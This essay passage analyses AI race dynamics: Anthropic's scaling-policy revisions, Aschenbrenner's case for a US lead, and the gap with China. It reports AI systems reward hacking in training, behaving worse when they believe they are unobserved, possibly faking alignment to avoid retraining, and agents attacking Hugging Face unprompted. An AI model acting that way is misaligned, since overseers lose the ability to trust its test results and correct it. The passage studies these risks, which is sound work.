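Deliberate corner-cutting is only part of the danger Amodei describes. He told Perrigo that the nature of the dangers is "an empirical question", and that answering it means building and studying powerful systems. If aligning AI turned out to be easy, Anthropic would press ahead and concentrate on misuse. If it was hard, the company would look for technical breakthroughs, and if it was nearly impossible, it would gather strong evidence and take it to governments. A company that starts with this much uncertainty can misjudge the dangers even when it acts in good faith.

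In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei sorts the risks of AI into five groups: AI systems acting on their own goals, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. A race between companies is not one of the five. His main worry about the first is that training an AI model is "more an art than a science".

Amodei describes an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but some of the environments made cheating possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. The problem could arise without anyone skipping a precaution. Amodei expects training to contain many more such traps, some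 of which may be discovered only when it is too late.

Tests before release may not catch them either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse. An honest lab could therefore see good test results and wrongly conclude that its model is safe.

Amodei argues that competition makes such errors more likely. He expects the race to make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and he fears that companies will remove their classifiers to save money. He accuses some unnamed companies of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualization of children in today's models, and doubts that they will deal with harder problems. He lists AI companies, by implication including his own, fourth among those who might use AI to seize power.

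By November 2026 Amodei was writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. The race to the top can spread the best available practice through the industry, but if Lifland is right, that practice is not yet good enough, and a lab could follow all of it and still cause a disaster by honest error.

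### The pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, was its main attempt to start a race to the top. The policy consisted of if-then commitments that required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed this up as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in Perrigo's article that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

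Until 2026 Anthropic kept the promise but revised the details. A footnote added in October 2024 let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The same update extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well. Anthropic admitted in its record of policy updates that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

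Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. It separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the second group alone. The policy explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that no such situation has yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to decide whether to pause.

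Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the higher safety standards alone. The research organization RAND, for instance, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also found that its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such trials finish. Fast development was therefore weakening the evidence, which makes an honest error more likely even at a company that wants to know the answer.

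Appendix A, on competitors, contains what remains of the promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In version 3.4, of July 2026, the conditions are as follows:

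| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
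| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these conditions requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the most dangerous case in the 2013 model. The company remains free to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1, and it writes that it would strongly consider doing so. If it judges the industry's risk to be high but goes ahead, largely because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, it must explain that reasoning in a risk report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. This is in effect a written procedure for making a deliberate tradeoff, and it at least makes it harder for the company to claim afterwards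 that it did not know about the risk.

The four updates since February have not restored the promise. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4 clarified that the research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Because the definition of "highly capable" depends on that threshold, the clarification also affects when Appendix A applies.

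*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, the first condition in the table requires a delay only when there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one too. Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to speed up AI research across the industry, so Appendix A probably did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

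### Why Anthropic dropped the promise, and why it slowed down anyway

Critics can reasonably say that competition overrode a safety promise, much as Hendrycks and colleagues predicted, since Anthropic's own explanation is largely about competitors. Anthropic's reply that pausing alone could make the world less safe is also reasonable. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so the risk rises if a careful leader drops out and a careless team wins.

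However, that reply is in some tension with the race to the top. Anthropic hopes that rivals will follow its example, but it dropped the pledge because it expected them to carry on if it stopped. Both could be true if rivals copy easy precautions but not burdensome ones. Even so, convincing commitments to caution can slow rivals in the Chicago model, and Anthropic gave up some of that influence by withdrawing the pledge.

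The pledge could only have had that effect if rivals believed it. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Amodei had suggested another explanation in a footnote to his January essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly found with the RSP how easy it is to draw lines that look important in advance but silly afterwards. That explains why the company would redraw its thresholds, but it is a weaker reason for giving up the general promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

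In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind about slowing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unprompted. He still opposes a complete halt.

Anthropic then slowed down without any pledge requiring it to. In late November it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next. Anthropic's shares rose about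 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it shows no obvious sign that investors punished the company for its caution.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic imposed on itself. He presents the company's measures as first steps, so it may lengthen the wait later. But the gap suggests that Anthropic would take more precautions if its rivals had to take them too. If so, the company is cutting corners to compete, even if it is open about it.

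### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

Anthropic considers the race to the top a partial success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

The timing fits Anthropic's account, but it fits other explanations about as well. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its author's work in 2023 with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. Rivals may therefore have been responding to METR as much as to Anthropic. Governments were also pressing for safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised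 to produce frameworks. Amodei counts the threat of regulation as part of how the race to the top works, so he can accept much of this. But these other influences make Anthropic's own contribution very hard to measure.

The classifiers are better evidence than the frameworks, because they cost money and, when Amodei wrote in January, nothing obliged companies to keep them. But rivals' models were probably reaching dangerous levels of biological knowledge around the same time, which would have given those companies their own reasons to act. Anthropic's example may also have loosened standards. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote about competitors, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, though it may have reached the idea independently.

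A more recent case has the same problem. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may have helped set that standard, but the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed governments and companies.

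### A former employee's objection

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) describes Amodei and the staff as sincerely altruistic, and argues that their sincerity is part of the problem. If they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have a strong moral reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

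Zarkesh sees this in the changes in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually it came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. The letter cites the unilateral pledge as a safety policy that ended under competitive pressure. It also argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its distrust of rivals and of China hindered cooperation.

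That distrust may sustain itself. The more charitably people at Anthropic view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify racing against it, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of it. Zarkesh recognized the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. A decision made this way is hard to classify, because the people making it know they are speeding up and adding risk, but believe the world would be in more danger if they fell behind. If they have misjudged their rivals, the tradeoff rests on an honest error, though one they had an incentive to make.

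The letter is one person's testimony and cannot show how Anthropic's leaders made any particular decision. Zarkesh also gives the company much credit for its safety research, for letting in outside evaluators and for delaying its next model. In the essay he published four days later, Amodei admitted to many mistakes but wrote that Anthropic's record validates its strategy. His test is whether the risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so people who disagree about how far to trust its rivals will probably keep disagreeing about Anthropic's record.

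Zarkesh expects the problem to matter most when labs negotiate over how to slow down together. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, information that frontier labs normally keep private. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same, but accepts that OpenAI may prefer a limit based on such figures because it would benefit from one. Any proposed limit will favour some labs and have real technical flaws. People at Anthropic may therefore find it hard to tell whether they are rejecting a proposal because it is flawed or because they would lose their lead.

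## Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead buys safety

Zarkesh fears that people at Anthropic will resist slowing down because they could lose their lead, but Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead makes slowing down feasible. He had spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI before publishing Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the future of AI, in June 2024. He makes his argument across two of its chapters, one on aligning superintelligence and one on competition with China. Amodei later defended export controls on similar grounds.

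### What a lead can pay for

Developers shape today's models partly by having people rate their answers and training the models to produce more of what the raters like. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner expects this to fail once models do work that people can't judge. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, a rater won't be able to tell whether the code contains a security hole.

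He is optimistic that researchers can solve this problem. They would first align systems somewhat smarter than people, using tools that look inside a model for signs of lying and AI assistants that help check the work. Those systems would then do most of the research needed to align their successors.

Aschenbrenner worries that once AI systems do AI research themselves, they might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year. The old safety methods would stop working in the same few months that failures became catastrophic. A developer might then have to delay for six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. Either choice lets a rival catch up, so he wants the United States and its allies to have a lead they can "cash in".

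A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a country's two-year lead. If the lead were only two months, the same delay would put the country four months behind, assuming its rival kept up its pace. Aschenbrenner thinks that during an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones, and so decide who dominates militarily. He concludes that a country only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race on. In the 2013 model, close rivals also take more risk.

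### Why not a treaty?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also see that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the others to be tempted too.

He compares this with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained little. If both had gone down to zero, a few secret warheads could have been decisive. An AI treaty would be closer to disarmament to zero. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. Under the deal, China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the benefits and an American promise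 not to interfere in its affairs.

Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dictatorships that superintelligence could make permanent. In the terms of the 2013 model, his enmity toward a Chinese victory is high. Although he wants the lead partly for safety's sake, someone with these priorities could knowingly accept some risk of misalignment to keep it.

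### A bad test result with a rival close behind

Aschenbrenner also allows for honest error. He expects moments of "ambiguous evidence", when the measurements look acceptable but there are a few warning signs, and nobody really understands what is going on.

He imagines how people in a lab might reason at such a moment. They have caught their AI system misbehaving in a test and adjusted the training until it stopped. Their automated researchers report that the alignment measurements look good, but the staff don't fully trust those researchers and have no scientific reason to think the fix will hold in much more powerful systems. "So, we'll probably be fine?" they conclude. Meanwhile, China has stolen a copy of their model and started its own intelligence explosion.

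Part of this is a deliberate tradeoff, because the staff know their evidence is weak and are going ahead anyway. Part of it could be an honest error, if they believe the danger is small. One test is what the same people would do with the same results if China were two years behind. If they would still put the risk at 5% but would stop to investigate, they are trading safety for speed. If they would put it at 5% and go ahead, the rival has made no difference, and any mistake is an honest one. If they would put it at 20%, competitive pressure has changed how they read the evidence, and they may not notice.

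The imagined lab seems closest to this last case. Its staff give several reasons for doubt, then reach a reassuring conclusion that none of those reasons supports. Their fix also weakens their evidence, because the model may have learned only to pass the test. Aschenbrenner himself advises labs not to train models against the tools that monitor them, for much the same reason.

With a lead, such a lab would lose less by stopping and would have less motive to interpret the results generously. A lead would be less help to a lab that had misread its results without any pressure.

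### A lab without rivals could still be misled

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explains why in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When people can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, they have what he calls ground truth. They can find a fault, change the training and check whether the fault is gone. If the model is smarter than its overseers, its actions may be too complex for them to follow and its faults too subtle to notice. They then can no longer tell a successful fix from a failed one, even if they have no competitors.

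Hubinger did not think this had happened yet. In late 2025 he considered most models fairly well aligned and wrote that people could still check their work directly. The misbehaviour researchers had found was easy to spot, partly because models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He expected misbehaviour to become harder to spot as models got better at recognizing tests.

Hubinger was most concerned about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering money and influence helps. A model trained this way might develop long-term goals of its own and pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes them. Once it pretends well enough, training has no bad behaviour to correct. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20% to 25%. Nearly two years later he still thought it the most worrying possibility, though developers had barely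 begun training models on such tasks.

One of his remedies is to build small models with known faults and use them to find out which training methods work. That takes time, and Hubinger notes that a race may leave too little at the end.

The number of developers also matters. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. If five labs estimate a danger honestly and each is somewhat wrong, the lab with the lowest estimate is likely to go first, and its estimate is the most likely to be too low.

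Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 already contains something like the ambiguous evidence Aschenbrenner describes. Anthropic argued, partly from experience with earlier models, that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. It also listed ways it could be wrong, for example that models might recognize tests more often than it believed, or change suddenly as they grew.

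In October, three METR researchers reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

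This kind of reassurance stops being valid as models improve. If a later model passed similar checks and then caused a disaster, Anthropic might have sincerely believed the model was safe. But it would also have known that outside reviewers thought the checks were too weak, so the error would be harder to excuse.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November after much deeper access to the company's data. It also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's reading differed and was more convenient for a company in a race, though this doesn't show that the race led to it.

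### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

Aschenbrenner's strategy works only if the United States can build and keep a lead without provoking something worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts his main premise, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and argues that if this is true, a race would be self-defeating.

If China can steal American research, the lead shrinks or disappears. If it can't, it faces total military defeat and has a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. China might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would have to be close, leaving none of the time set aside for safety.

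Their argument about control also starts from the premise that, to overwhelm every other military, one country's AI would have to improve so fast that nobody else could keep up. Very fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Aschenbrenner agrees about the speed, which is why he wants the leading country to have time in reserve. He and they disagree about whether it would still have that time when it needed it.

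Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint. In their example game, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, and even a moderately convincing system of inspections might be enough to make it the better choice.

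The most important figure is the 2 assigned to winning alone. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Aschenbrenner expects a victory by the democracies to be worth a great deal, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect war, loss of control or a concentration of power at home to spoil it. Even with Katzke and Futerman's figures, two countries that distrust each other enough will both race, and this distrust is a large part of Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty.

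They think inspectors could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would need enormous facilities and would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems less certain now that companies are approaching the same goal with commercial models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make cheating easier.

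Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous". His answer is the deal he would offer once American victory was certain, but that is also when a rival has least to lose by attacking. Rendall and colleagues are somewhat less worried, because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over seemingly harmless research. They still think such a power might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way.

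Rendall and colleagues also warn that talk of a race could start one. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but think it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that it already is. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, though the timing doesn't show that he influenced it. Aschenbrenner could reply that China will notice the technology's importance whatever Americans write. He expected both governments to notice as AI revenues soared and programming was automated. That is plausible, but China may be easier to bargain with if it notices later and has less reason to feel threatened.

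Another objection is that the United States might gain a lead and then not use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it aims to dominate AI but has shown little concern about alignment. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that no lab had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's six-week delay have since weakened that complaint, though both sacrifices were small compared with the six months he had in mind.

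### The price of safety

A country would need only a small lead to take safety measures if they cost little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2025) estimated the cost of the rules campaigners were then proposing. Laws in California and New York would make large developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, against at least $25 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that paperwork, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

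Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. The rules would cut this advantage to about 9.8 to one. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, it would shrink by three to six days.

The measures Aschenbrenner has in mind would take far more computing power than current safety laws do. He suggests, for instance, that monitoring AI systems may take as much computing power as running them. On the same scale, a country that gave up half its computing power to monitoring would lose roughly four to seven months. Alexander's estimate is therefore a good answer to people who say current safety laws will hand victory to China, but it is little help in judging how much caution would slow a country down during an intelligence explosion.

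He also argues that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Rules that make labs protect their models also keep out Chinese spies, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. He thinks selling China advanced chips would damage the lead far more than safety rules would, possibly cutting the American advantage in new computing power from at least 10:1 to about 2:1. The United States has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

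### The gap with China in late 2026

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American labs. One Chinese model, Yi-Large, had matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. But he thought China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms from poorly protected American labs. He expected China to catch up unless the labs' security improved very soon.

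China has come much closer since then. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of AI capability and found that the best one whose weights anyone can download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 3 December it was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so Moonshot reached that level a little over seven weeks after Anthropic.

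Other measures show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Its October estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones.

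Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights, which may make later cybersecurity comparisons harder to interpret. The precaution is slight evidence against the idea that Chinese developers will be less careful.

Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete, but it is less clear that it did so in the way he feared. Alexander described a Chinese strategy of following a year or two behind in AI models and trying to win in robots, factories and drones. That differs considerably from the all-out national effort Aschenbrenner told Americans to prepare for.

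None of these figures directly measures the lead he had in mind, between the best systems each country could put to work on AI research when an intelligence explosion began. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American labs hold back more than Chinese ones, the real lead is longer. Test scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model a country can run. With several times the computing power, the United States could run far more automated researchers, and a three-month gap might widen quickly, though a single theft could close it.

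If the real lead is between three and seven months, a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Even the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require could use up nearly all of a three-month lead, if it slowed American labs by its full length and Chinese labs ignored it. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, the United States would then have little margin for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back recently with Chinese rivals only months behind. Their restraint does not refute his prediction of a reckless race, because the prediction applies to an intelligence explosion, when each month would matter much more.

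A national lead also doesn't give any one company a lead over its domestic rivals. On the index that Willison cited in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score. If either company paused for six months, it would lose ground to the other, however far behind China was. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of the work, which could remove this problem. While the labs remain separate, they would need a common rule or an agreement among themselves before any of them could use the country's lead to slow down without falling behind the others.
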